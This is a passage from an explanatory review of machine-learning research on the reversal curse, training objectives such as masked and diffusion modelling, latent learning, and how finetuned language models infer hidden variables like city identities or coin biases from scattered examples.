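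### A proof for small models

Zhu and colleagues prove that the reversal curse occurs in two simplified models. The first, the bilinear model, generalizes the table of four words. Every word has a fixed vector of d random numbers, with a length close to 1. To score a possible next word y after the word x, the model computes xᵀΘy, where Θ is a square table of weights that training adjusts. The model then turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. If each word's vector instead had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, Θ would be the table of four words.

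Suppose the model trains on the two-word document "x y". One gradient step with learning rate η adds η x(y − v̄)ᵀ to Θ, where v̄ is the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The change in each score follows by multiplying out:

- the score of y after x changes by η (x·x)((y − v̄)·y)
- the score of x after y changes by η (y·x)((y − v̄)·x)

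In the first line, x·x is about 1, and the other factor is also about 1 at the start of training. In the second line, both factors are small, because two random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles. With d = 1,000, y·x is typically about 0.03 in size, so the reverse score changes by roughly a thousandth as much as the forward score.

In the formal setting, the model trains on many pairs in both orders and on a single pair in one order only. The result compares two losses over time, L for the training data and L_rev for the missing reversal:

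L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

ε can be as small as we like if d is large enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, training that cuts the loss to a thousandth of its initial value leaves the reversal loss at 93% or more of its initial value. The pairs seen in both orders don't help because their updates lie along other directions.

A symmetric Θ, which would work like the tied table, could fit this training set very well, so the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity. Gradient descent never reaches that solution because each step adds only the part that helps predict the current document.

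The second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the network so that a single table, Y, holds a score for each possible next word after each entity. Under their assumptions, the prediction after "B ←" depends only on the row of Y for B. If training includes only "A → B", that row is never updated and stays at zero. Each of the M words in the vocabulary therefore keeps a probability of 1/M after "B ←", while the probability of B after "A →" approaches 1.

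The proof relies on several simplifications. It treats Y as a free table, although in a real transformer Y is a product of matrices that include the word vectors, so changing one word's vector would change many entries at once. The table starts at zero, so the network starts with nothing learned. The most restrictive simplification is that the last token read, the arrow, can attend only to the one token before it. The arrow therefore has no effect on the prediction, so the network could not use the fact that the two arrows are opposites even if the training data made it obvious.

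To test whether the result holds without these simplifications, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer with learned word vectors on 200 pairs of entities. The model saw 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the missing reversals. The scores for the untrained direction stayed near zero. The model failed to reverse facts even though it could in principle have used the arrows, but it had a vocabulary of only 800 words and no pretraining.

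The proof also may not extend to large models. Zhu and colleagues use the same method to show that a one-layer transformer trained separately on "A → B" and "B → C" can't go directly from A to C. Yet the finetuned models of Treutlein and colleagues could pick out a typical food of City 50337, which seems to combine a link learned in finetuning with one learned in pretraining. Deep pretrained networks can sometimes do what the proof rules out for one-layer transformers, so for them the evidence for the reversal curse is still only experimental.

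### Facts within a larger body of knowledge

The model has only one description to connect with each invented celebrity's name. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a set of related facts. They took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the model's existing knowledge couldn't help. "Dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". They wrote these facts into 2,200 articles of 4 to 20 sentences in varied styles, and finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them.

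The reverse of this fact would be "abmes include gruds". For facts like this, finetuning alone gave results somewhat above chance. Each wrong option stood in the right relation to some other item in the data, so the model couldn't choose correctly just by recognizing which words usually go together. But the model did considerably worse than when the articles were in its prompt.

This is a mild problem for the strict account. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached the reversed facts by another route. Training on "birds include eagles" doesn't directly teach that eagles are birds, but if the articles also state that eagles have wings, the model may associate eagles with birds through their shared properties. The bilinear model illustrates how this could happen. Its reverse score barely moves because the vectors for x and y are almost at right angles, but if other training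 made them more alike, training on a fact in one direction would also change the score for the other. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Gemini. A less interesting possibility is that some articles happened to mention the two categories in the opposite order, several sentences apart.

The necessity claim is compatible with either explanation, since the shared properties and the later mentions would all have lowered the loss on some trained token. But then the order in which a fact appears isn't enough to predict whether a model can reverse it. We would also have to know what other information the training data contains about the two things, and how much that information makes their representations overlap.

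Lampinen and colleagues ran a simpler test with isolated comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "less" and "more" in the sentence "glon are ... dangerous than femp". Putting the comparisons in the prompt again worked better than finetuning on them, but by a smaller margin than in the celebrity test. They suspect that the nonsense words make reasoning over a long prompt harder. All of their experiments used one model, so they don't show how much the gap varies between models.

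### Latent learning

Researchers have also described the failure more generally, as a case of not learning what the current task doesn't require. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, borrow the name from experiments on rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. They had learned where things were without needing to know at the time. (The word "latent" here means "not yet in use". It has nothing to do with the latent variables that models infer from scattered observations.)

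Lampinen and colleagues describe training examples as triples of an input x, a task t and the correct output f(x, t). For example, x could be the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and t the question "Who did Plato teach?" Another task t′ would be "Who taught Aristotle?" The model may know how to answer questions like the second, may even expect one after reading the sentence, and may answer it easily when the sentence is in the prompt. They claim that training on the first question still won't, in general, enable the model to answer the second without the sentence in the prompt.

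This is essentially the necessity claim with "task" in place of "direction". It covers more cases than reversal, such as a fact learned in one language and needed in another, or an agent that learned a route to one object in a maze and then has to find a different object it passed on the way. It also suggests that if a system can retrieve the original document and put it back into the prompt, the model can use the information in whatever way the new question requires.

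The formulation is less precise than the loss formula, though. Lampinen and colleagues expect generalization to fail only when the two tasks are "sufficiently different", and they offer no way to measure that difference in advance. The loss formula shows which probability is missing when an isolated fact is reversed, but for a new language or a new goal, someone would have to determine how much the two tasks share inside the network before using the claim to predict anything. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge several studies in which models did use facts from other training documents, though usually with low accuracy.

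### Necessity, sufficiency and efficiency

The reversal experiments mostly support the necessity claim, provided that the two directions use separate weights. The experiments with invented celebrities show that the reverse link doesn't form when nothing in training requires it. The results on biographies in which every sentence opens with the name, and on the order of employer and city, are more informative. In both cases the words came in a suitable order and the model still failed to learn a link it didn't need, which shows that position in the text doesn't explain the failure.

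The sufficiency claim fits this evidence poorly. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training, a general ability to search for a person by their attributes would have lowered the loss on reversed questions about 50,000 people, much as knowing the bias of one coin helps predict thousands of flips. The models didn't acquire that ability. They could instead memorize the answer for each person, which fits the training data equally well. The sufficiency claim might still hold if it excluded abilities that the network has no practical way to compute. A model that has stored 100,000 biographies under people's names may have no way to search them by birth date in one pass, even if doing so would lower its loss.

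The efficiency claim is consistent with all of these results, but they don't independently support it. Where the two directions use mostly separate weights, it predicts the same failure as the necessity claim. For the models trained on 50,000 reversed answers, the efficiency claim implies that memorizing all of them takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to search. That could well be true, but none of these studies measured it.

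## What happens when training also asks for the reverse direction?

The second prediction of the loss-usefulness account is that a model can reverse a fact once training requires it to predict the source from the target. Adding a reworded, reversed version of every fact to the training data would be a weak test, because the model could repeat an answer it had trained on. The more informative experiments keep the original sentences and change which words the model has to predict and which words it predicts them from.

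### Reading the text backwards

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. The models still read from left to right, but in the reversed copy of a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name comes before his, so the loss now includes a term for predicting his name from hers.

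Training on reversed text works for longer names only if the reversal keeps the words of each name in order. In one test, the researchers paired made-up names, trained a model on every pair in the forward order and half of the pairs in the backward order, and tested it on the remaining pairs in the backward order. With ordinary training, the model scored 0%. Reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% when each name had two words, but 16.9% with three words and 2.0% with five. Reversing the text while keeping each name in its normal word order gave 100% at every length.

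A test on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies shows why. After training on text reversed word by word, a model that read all of a person's attributes could give the last name 99.3% of the time and the full name 0.0% of the time. After training on reversed text that kept names whole, it gave the full name 99.0% of the time and the last name alone 0.3% of the time. Word-by-word reversal puts the last name before the first name after the attributes, while the other reversal keeps the first name before the last. Each model could begin its answer only with the word that training had required it to predict at that point.

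Neither model could name a person from the birth date alone. The reversed biographies put every attribute before the name, so the model never had to predict the name from a single attribute. On the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, reversal that kept names whole raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on name-first facts from 0% to 89.7%. It raised the score on description-first facts only from 4.0% to 6.0%. For those facts, the model has to produce a whole description, and the training text had scrambled its words. Reversing random segments of up to 25 tokens kept longer phrases intact and raised that score to 70.0%.

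### Filling in blanks

A developer can also keep the word order and train the model to fill in hidden words. If the model has to fill the blank in "___ directed 'A Journey Through Time'", the loss includes the probability of the name given the description, even though the name comes first in the sentence. This requires bidirectional attention, which lets each position use the words to its right as well as those to its left.

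*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* has the cleanest comparison, because one of its models, GLM, can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks. The researchers finetuned the same GLM each way, on the same celebrity facts with the same settings. They also adapted Llama, an ordinary left-to-right model, to fill in blanks during finetuning.

| Model | Objective | Trained direction | Reverse |
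|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Blanks, half of the time | 69.7% | 68.3% |

Exact-match scoring again favors names over descriptions, so reverse scores can be higher than forward scores. The rows in each pair differ only in the training objective, so the failure can't be due to the facts or to anything GLM or Llama learned in pretraining.

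However, hiding words at random doesn't always make the source hard to predict. Kitouni and colleagues point out that a name often has several tokens, and that a model given one of them can predict the others without using the description. Suppose a name has three tokens and training hides each token with a probability of 15%, the usual rate for models of this kind. Training then hides the whole name about once in 300 passes. If each pass instead draws its own hiding rate at random between 0 and 100%, training hides the whole name in a quarter of passes, although a high rate also hides much of the description.

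In their tests on invented pairs of multi-token names, a model trained with a fixed masking rate scored 22% backwards and 21% forwards, while one trained with a random rate scored 100% in both directions. In invented biographies, the model with the random rate could give a full name from a birth date 68% of the time. Some of its training passes must have hidden the name and left little besides the date. Reaching that score took many times as much training as learning to answer perfectly in the forward direction.

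The same arithmetic may explain a failure in GLM and Llama that puzzled the researchers. When the training facts put the description before the name, training the models to fill in blanks made the right description more probable given the name, but the models still rarely produced it. The researchers suspect that pretraining had taught the models to expect one name to have many descriptions. But Llama's finetuning hid only 15% of tokens, so most of each description stayed visible, and the model seldom had to produce the words from the name alone.

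### When the model can copy the answer

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, got a similar effect from ordinary left-to-right models. Each training example shows the model a copy of a document with some words replaced by a special token, asks for the original, and then gives the original as the answer. The loss is computed only on the answer. When the copy hides the name, the model has to produce the name after reading the description.

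On the name-first celebrity facts, Llama with 8 billion weights went from 0% to 95% on reversed questions. On description-first facts, it went from 3% to 92%, which supports the arithmetic above, since the copies had anywhere from 5% to 95% of their words hidden. These scores measure the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so they are more lenient than exact matching. Adding paraphrases, the usual way to improve finetuning, left scores on reversed questions near 0% when the paraphrases kept the original order.

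Two control experiments distinguish this account from the simpler idea that the loss only has to cover the source. In the first, no words in the copy were masked. The loss covered every word of the answer, including the name, but the model could copy them all and learned nothing it could use later. In the second, random tokens replaced the entire copy. The model had to produce the name with no evidence before it, as in ordinary finetuning, and its accuracy fell to the same level. Masked finetuning worked only when the model needed the description to predict the name.

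Reversing the text worked much worse for Pan and colleagues than for Golovneva and colleagues. With reversed copies that kept names whole, Llama scored only 12.5% on the name-first facts. Its accuracy in the trained direction was also modest, at 64%, and Pan and colleagues ran this comparison without paraphrases, so the model may not have learned the facts well in either direction. The result also shows a gap in the prediction, because reversed text differs from an ordinary English question and the loss doesn't guarantee that learning from one will help with the other.

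On real text, the gains have been smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens in both directions. When they gave it the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computing. In Kitouni and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia passages, random-rate hiding raised a small model's accuracy on reversed questions from 4.3% to 7.9%. Masked finetuning did much better on Wikipedia articles about recent events, where Llama scored 93%, compared with 28% after ordinary finetuning. The 28% was well above zero because the articles mention many things in more than one order.

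### Models that always fill in blanks

A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over several steps, and it trains by recovering masked words from whatever remains visible. *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the 2025 paper on a model called LLaDA with 8 billion weights, tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) gives these scores:

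| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA has a much smaller gap between directions than Qwen, but mainly because it is worse at giving the next line. It scores 4.4 points higher than Qwen on the previous line, which could be chance with 496 questions. The two models' pretraining also differed, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the objective than the GLM experiment.

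He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that diffusion models can still struggle with reversal. They continued LLaDA's pretraining on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", and finetuned it to answer the question "A's parent is whom?", masking only the answer. The model scored 92.0% on "Who is A's parent?" and 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" The finetuning trained only the forward prediction, so the account would lead us to expect this gap. But the model scored even lower, 24.5%, on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the forward question. Much of its trouble was therefore with new wording, including that of the reversed question.

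When He and colleagues instead trained the model on "B's child is whom?" in the second stage, it scored 94.8% on that question and 47.9% on the parent question, reversing the earlier pattern. The word order of the pretraining facts had not changed, so the direction the finetuning loss covered decided which question the model answered well.

### The same loss with different results

All these methods train the model to predict the source from the target, but often in a different form from the test. A masked model trained on "A is B" may learn to fill in "___ is B", while the reversal question is closer to "B is ___". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that the objective alone doesn't explain why training on the first form improves performance on the second.

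The explanation there uses a one-layer model in which the visible word B adds this amount to the score of A at the blank:

α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A, and α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B. A gradient step on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B). If Y(A, B) doesn't depend on B's position, the same evidence is available for "B is ___", as long as the blank there also attends to B.

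Whether Y depends on position is a choice in the network's design, and the researchers tested three designs with the same objective. They trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order, such as "d" before "D", and then asked for "d" with the blank after "D". With a design that mixes each word's position into its representation, the model scored 11.5% on reversed order. With one that uses position only to decide where to attend, it scored 43.1%. With a second design of that sort, which adds a simple penalty for distance, it scored 99.8%. All three scored above 98% in the trained order. (These are the results for sequences of ten tokens.)

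Models that minimized the same loss almost equally well on the same data differed greatly in how well they reversed facts. This counts against the sufficiency claim unless that claim is limited to predictions in the setting that the loss covered. A link that lowers the training loss does seem to form, but the network's design determines how far it generalizes.

### Never asking for the source

These experiments all add something to training, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues took methods that fix the failure to reverse facts and removed the part that is essential according to the account.

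They compared three objectives: ordinary next-token prediction; masked language modelling, in which a network with bidirectional attention fills in hidden words; and the masked finetuning of Pan and colleagues. The first of their four benchmarks, Simple Reversal, trained small models from scratch on three-token facts, each made of a source, a relation and a target, drawn from 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The other three were the invented comparisons and the invented hierarchy of categories that Lampinen and colleagues had tested on Gemini, and the celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. For these three, the researchers finetuned pretrained models, using BERT-Large (340 million weights) for masked language modelling and Gemma 3 (4 billion) for the other two objectives.

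Each benchmark included some facts in both orders, to show the models that the relations are reversible, and tested reversal on facts that had appeared in only one order. Next-token prediction scored close to 0%. The other two objectives did better until the researchers changed the masking so that it could hide the relation and the target but never the source.

| Benchmark | Facts trained in both orders | Masked language modelling | Masked finetuning | Source never hidden |
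|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 99% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented comparisons | 40% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 50% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The researchers left out the hierarchy because this change is not well defined there. The two middle columns don't show which objective is better, because their results on the last two benchmarks come from different models. In the last column, which is the one that matters for the account, reversal disappeared even though bidirectional attention, the masked copy and the other hidden words all remained.

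In this version of masked finetuning, the model still had to predict the source, because the loss covers the whole original sentence. But the copy in the prompt always showed the source, so the model could repeat it. As in the control without any hidden words, the model learns nothing about the target from predicting a source it can copy.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a masked language model, hiding the source and the relation but never the target. The model used the target to fill in other words at every training step. Yet when they gave it the source and relation and asked for the target, in exactly the order of the training sentence, it scored 0%. Models fail here for the same reason as in the reversal curse, although no reversal is involved. A model can use a word thousands of times to predict other words without learning to predict that word from the words around it.

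These results support the necessity claim more directly than the original failures, which showed that the ability is missing when nothing in training requires it. Here the ability was present and disappeared when the researchers removed the one prediction that required it. The researchers note that if developers compute the loss only on an assistant's replies, the model may learn to respond to the facts in users' messages without being able to reliably produce them.

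A model could also pass reversal tests by learning to answer A whenever it sees B, whatever the relation between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues checked for this by asking the successful models, which had trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon", what glon are more dangerous than. The models never answered "femp". Kitouni and colleagues did find this error in a model trained on reversed sentences with nothing to mark them as reversed. It treated relations as symmetric in 44% of cases, and putting a marker around the reversed text removed the error.

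### When hiding the source is not enough

On Simple Reversal, the researchers also varied which of the three parts they hid. Masked finetuning had some success with every variant that sometimes hid the source, and none with the others. For the masked language model, hiding only the source did not work reliably, and only hiding both the source and the target worked consistently.

This is a problem for the sufficiency claim, since hiding the source makes the model predict it from the target, and that prediction lowers the loss. Coda-Forno and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible explanation follows from the one-layer analysis. The evidence is to the right of the blank in "[blank] > B" but to the left of it in the test question "B < [blank]". If hiding the source always meant hiding the first token, the model never had to fill in the last token and may not have learned where to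 look for the evidence in that case. Masked finetuning wouldn't have this problem because the model writes out the whole sentence, including the last word, in every example. Hiding the target only in unrelated facts would test this explanation. If reversal then worked, the model had already learned the link but lacked practice with final blanks.

### One stored fact or two

A masked model that can answer in both directions might hold a single representation of the fact that it can use from either end, or a separate entry for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out which.

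They recorded the activations in each layer just before the model answered, for example after "A >" and after "B <". Then they measured the cosine distance between them, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. On average over 20 facts, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart under both objectives. For the masked language model, the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

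Two representations can be far apart and still have a regular relation, as when the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". To test for such a relation, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the forward fact, and trained a linear classifier (a probe) to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. After masked finetuning, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reversal from a pair of unrelated facts. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that models trained with either objective store the two directions as separate entries, but they caution that a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear mapping between them.

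The activations are weaker evidence than they look, because the two questions start from different words and need different answers. The activations would differ even if both answers came from one stored number. The tied table of four words, for example, has a single weight for Scholz and chancellor, but the two questions use rows with no input in common, so the cosine distance between those inputs would be 1. The measurements can show that the model lacks a shared representation when it answers, but not how many copies of the fact its weights store.

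The behavior of the models is better evidence. If one entry served both directions, training on "A > B" with the source always visible would have written it, and reversal would have worked. Instead, each direction appeared only when the loss required it. In the table of four words with separate weights, filling in "___ chancellor" updates the chancellor row and raises the probability of "Scholz" from 0.25 to 0.48, just as the forward prediction did for "chancellor". The model ends up with two entries because it made two kinds of prediction. (Why a network would treat an entity as one thing when it is the source and another when it is the target is the subject of *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025).)

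### Would one entry have been cheaper?

Storing two entries per fact seems wasteful, which could be a problem for the efficiency claim. In Simple Reversal, 19,800 of the 20,000 facts appeared in both orders. Choosing one of 1,000 entities takes about 10 bits, so the forward facts contain roughly 200,000 bits. Storing the reverse facts separately takes about 200,000 more. A network that could work out each reverse fact from the forward one would need almost no extra storage and would have answered the 200 test questions correctly. The models trained by next-token prediction answered almost none of them.

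The other benchmarks are a weaker test because fewer of their facts appeared in both orders. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that most facts appeared in both orders in every benchmark, but their appendix gives 40% for the comparisons and 50% for the celebrities. If 40 of 100 facts appear in both orders, storing each order separately takes 140 entries, while sharing one entry per fact takes 100. Sharing then saves less than a third of the entries, compared with almost half in Simple Reversal.

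But the efficiency claim is about how much the weights change, and storing fewer facts doesn't always take a smaller change. In the bilinear model of Zhu and colleagues, storing the link from x to y adds a multiple of xyᵀ to the table of weights Θ, and storing the link from y to x adds a multiple of yxᵀ. If we measure a change by the sum of its squared entries, and each word's vector has length 1, either link alone has size 1. The two together have size

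2 + 2(x·y)²

which is almost exactly 2, because the vectors of two different words are nearly at right angles. A symmetric table, the "shared" solution, consists of these same two terms. It costs just as much as two separate entries, and for a fact that appeared in one order only, the reverse link would double the cost without lowering the loss. On this measure, the efficiency claim predicts what the models did.

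Only a network that can read one entry from either end can make this saving. The tied table was built to do this. A transformer would have to learn how, perhaps by searching its stored facts for one that ends in B. That ability might take a larger change to the weights than 19,800 extra entries, or might be beyond what the network can compute in one pass. The result is therefore evidence against the efficiency claim about information, that training finds the shortest description of the data, but only weak evidence against the claim about weights until someone measures the weights.

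To test whether the two directions share anything in the weights, one copy of a model could train on 10,000 facts in both orders and another on 20,000 unrelated facts in one order. Both would see the same number of sentences and train to the same loss. If the first copy's weights moved clearly less, the two directions would share something that reversal tests miss. If both copies' weights moved equally far, the first copy gained nothing from half of its sentences following from the other half. A harder test would shrink the network until it had room for about 20,000 entries but not 40,000. A model that still learned both orders would have to share entries between them, and it should start to answer reversed questions it had never trained on.

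## Does the account explain why models infer hidden variables from scattered evidence?

According to the loss-usefulness account, a model should learn a hidden variable when thousands of training examples depend on it. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in five tasks, and GPT-3.5 did better than their baselines in all five. How strongly these results support the account depends on what else would have lowered the loss. If a model could have predicted its training examples just as well by memorizing them, the hidden variable's usefulness can't fully explain why the model learned it.

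| Task | What is hidden | What the model learned to predict | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The identity of five places | Distances and compass directions | 25,225 |
| Coins | The biases of four coins | Single flips | 6,000, repeated four times |
| Functions | 19 functions with meaningless names | Outputs for given inputs | 96,000 |
| Mixture | Which two of five functions are in use | Outputs, with no function names | 6,000 |
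| Parity | Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of variables is odd | 32,000 |

In every task, the researchers computed the loss only on the model's replies and never trained the model to state the latent. They then asked new kinds of questions whose answers depend on the latent. A model might sometimes say "Paris" or "x+14" regardless of what it had learned, so for most open questions they also measured how often it gave that answer when asked about a different city or function. A model that always named one of the 19 functions would average 1 in 19 on this baseline, or about 5%.

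### Cities and coins

For each hidden city, GPT-3.5 trained on 5,045 questions about its distance and direction from other places, nearly all of them real cities at least 2,000 km away. The researchers randomly shifted each distance by up to 200 km to keep it from matching a figure the model had memorized in pretraining. Ten finetuned models then estimated distances to faraway cities that were not in the training data, with a typical error of 283 km. They named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about its food, where the wrong options were dishes from neighboring countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%. Chance would be 20% with five options.

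Memorizing could have lowered the loss on many of these examples. Each question came in five phrasings, so a model that stored about 500 distances for each hidden place could have reused each distance across phrasings. For a new city, it would have had to estimate the distance from the stored distances to nearby cities, but a model that can do this reliably already represents roughly where the hidden place is. So the task does test whether the model infers a location.

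The noisy distances alone don't identify the city, though. A model that placed City 50337 in Orléans, about 110 km from Paris, would have predicted them almost as well. The answer "Paris" comes partly from a bias toward famous cities, which also led GPT-3.5 to mistake Ankara for Istanbul. The researchers chose five famous cities to avoid such errors. They report that GPT-3.5 could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% score therefore comes from favorable cases.

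In the coin task, a model could have learned sixty separate rates, one for each way of presenting each coin, instead of four biases. It would then have had no rate for a new kind of question, such as whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads, or which coin was most likely to land on a given side. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions about the direction of a bias, which suggests it had learned something common to the presentations. But it failed to tell biased coins from fair ones.

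The strength of a model's preference for the answer 0.8 identified which coin it had trained on for all eight GPT-4 models and 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models. This is weaker evidence of precise counting than it appears, because finetuning had exaggerated the biases to about 0.82 and 0.97, so the models' biases differed more than the coins' did.

### Functions with and without names

For the 19 functions, a memorized table would have lowered the loss nearly as much as the rule, so the task tests the efficiency claim more than the usefulness of the hidden variable. The models could define most of the simple functions and work backwards from an output to an input. They could also combine functions they had seen only as individual input-output pairs, but not well. They beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20 when adding or subtracting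 two functions' results.

The models struggled to define functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x+2 and −5x+3. The amount of training doesn't explain this. The researchers sampled 3x+2 as often as x+14, which the models could define, and trained the models on combinations of both with other functions. Learning either rule would have reduced the loss by about the same amount, so the difference probably lies in how easily the pretrained network can represent the rule or put it into words.

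In all of these tasks the latent has a name, even if the name is meaningless, and the model can attach what it learns to that name. Treutlein and colleagues designed the mixture task to remove the name. They gave each model two functions from a list of five: x+5, x−1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. In each training document, the model saw three inputs in turn and had to predict the output for each, with the same one of its two functions used throughout. The documents never mentioned that there were two functions.

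The models learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly. But when given a list of all five functions and asked which could have produced the outputs, GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline. GPT-4 did somewhat better.

Knowing the latent, the pair of functions, helps mainly with the first output, because a capable model can usually work out the function from the prompt after one input and output. For the first output, the best a model can do is give each of two answers a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gave all five functions equal probability would have a loss of 1.61 nats. The difference of 0.92 nats is more than ten times the reduction in loss per flip from learning the bias of a 0.7 coin. If the size of the reduction determined how well a model can report a latent, the mixture should have been one of the easier cases.

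Memorizing a table of answers could have lowered the training loss by the same amount. Each model saw every input about 45 times with each function, which is enough to memorize two answers for each of the 198 inputs. A model that did so would predict the first output well without representing the two functions as anything it could list.

### Eight hidden bits

In the parity task, eight variables with random five-letter names each stood for 0 or 1. Each training example contained a short program that added four to six of these variables, with repeats allowed, and a question about whether the total was odd. When later asked for the value of one variable, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

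The training loss falls only once a model knows every variable that matters in a sum. If it knows three of four variables and has no idea about the fourth, its best prediction for the total is still 50%. This is one reason researchers consider parity hard to learn. Repeated variables may help the models start learning, because a variable that appears twice cancels out. About 18% of all possible five-variable sums reduce to a single variable this way, which accounts for roughly 1,900 of the 32,000 examples. The models could have learned some values from those examples and used them to work out the rest, though the researchers did not examine the order of learning.

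The models could also have memorized the answers. If we ignore the order of the variables, there are 2,838 different sums, and each came up about eleven times on average, so a model that stored the answers would have predicted most of the examples. But the finetuned models could predict which of two words a program would print when the choice depended on one variable, which requires the value of that variable. Learning eight values takes far less storage than learning 2,838 answers, so the result fits the efficiency claim well. This is also the case where pretraining contributes least, because it had taught the models how to add and what a variable is, but not the values of variables with random names.

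### The same examples in the prompt

The experiments with examples in the prompt make it unlikely that the finetuned models had only memorized their training examples and worked out the hidden variable when asked about it. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than the finetuned models in every task, averaged over the questions. It failed to find the hidden city from 200 examples, and it essentially failed in the coin and parity tasks too. It beat the baselines in the function and mixture tasks, but its performance on the mixture task got worse as the number of examples grew.

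A model that can't find a hidden city from 200 distances in its prompt probably can't find one from distances it has to recall first. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned the hidden variables during finetuning, which fits Evans's suggestion that some of the reasoning happens during training. There were few examples, but the scores hardly improved between 10 and 200. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the city examples in its prompt, but still worse than finetuned models.

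### Using a latent without being able to state it

The account explains why a model would learn to use the location of Paris, but no training example rewarded it for naming the city. Several results suggest that naming depends on something other than the training loss.

GPT-4 described the coins better than GPT-3.5 did, although it predicted the flips no better, and the same pattern appeared in the mixture and parity tasks. Of two Llama 3 models trained on the parity task, the one with 8 billion weights was better at stating the value of a variable, while the one with 70 billion was better at using the value inside other programs.

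The prompts also helped the models infer the hidden variables. In the city task, every prompt in training and testing began with a note that a company gives each city a numerical ID and that the assistant has access to the real names, so the model did not have to discover that "City 50337" was a code for a real place. In the mixture task, the models answered better when the researchers first showed them a training example with its outputs blanked out, presumably because the example helped them identify which situation the question was about.

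### One vector for one concept

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, proposed a mechanism that would explain why a model that learns to use a hidden variable can also state it. They suggest that finetuning mostly teaches the network to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. This vector pushes the network towards a concept it learned in pretraining. Because the network uses that concept for many purposes, a push that improves the training predictions also changes its answers to questions that training never covered.

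They finetuned Gemma 3, Google's open model with 12 billion weights, on the city and function tasks and on choices between a risky and a safe option. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional matrix beside them. They could add such a matrix to every layer or to only one.

If what a single-layer LoRA adds works like a steering vector, it should be roughly the same for any text. The researchers recorded the addition at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these 40 vectors lay along the same line, though their lengths could differ. The researchers then replaced the addition with a single vector along that line. For the function 3x+2, the model still answered questions about the function correctly, though less reliably than with LoRA. They also trained a vector from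 scratch instead of using LoRA, and it did as well as LoRA or better on cities, functions and risky choices.

In the city and function tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only where the code name appeared. If "City 50337" is Tokyo, training adjusts the vector until the later layers predict the right distances. The parts of the network that recall a city's name or its food use the same activations, so they now also produce the answers for Tokyo, although no training example required that. In the table of four words, a step that taught one direction also taught the other if they shared a weight. Here the distance questions and the naming question share a concept, which pretraining has already connected to both.

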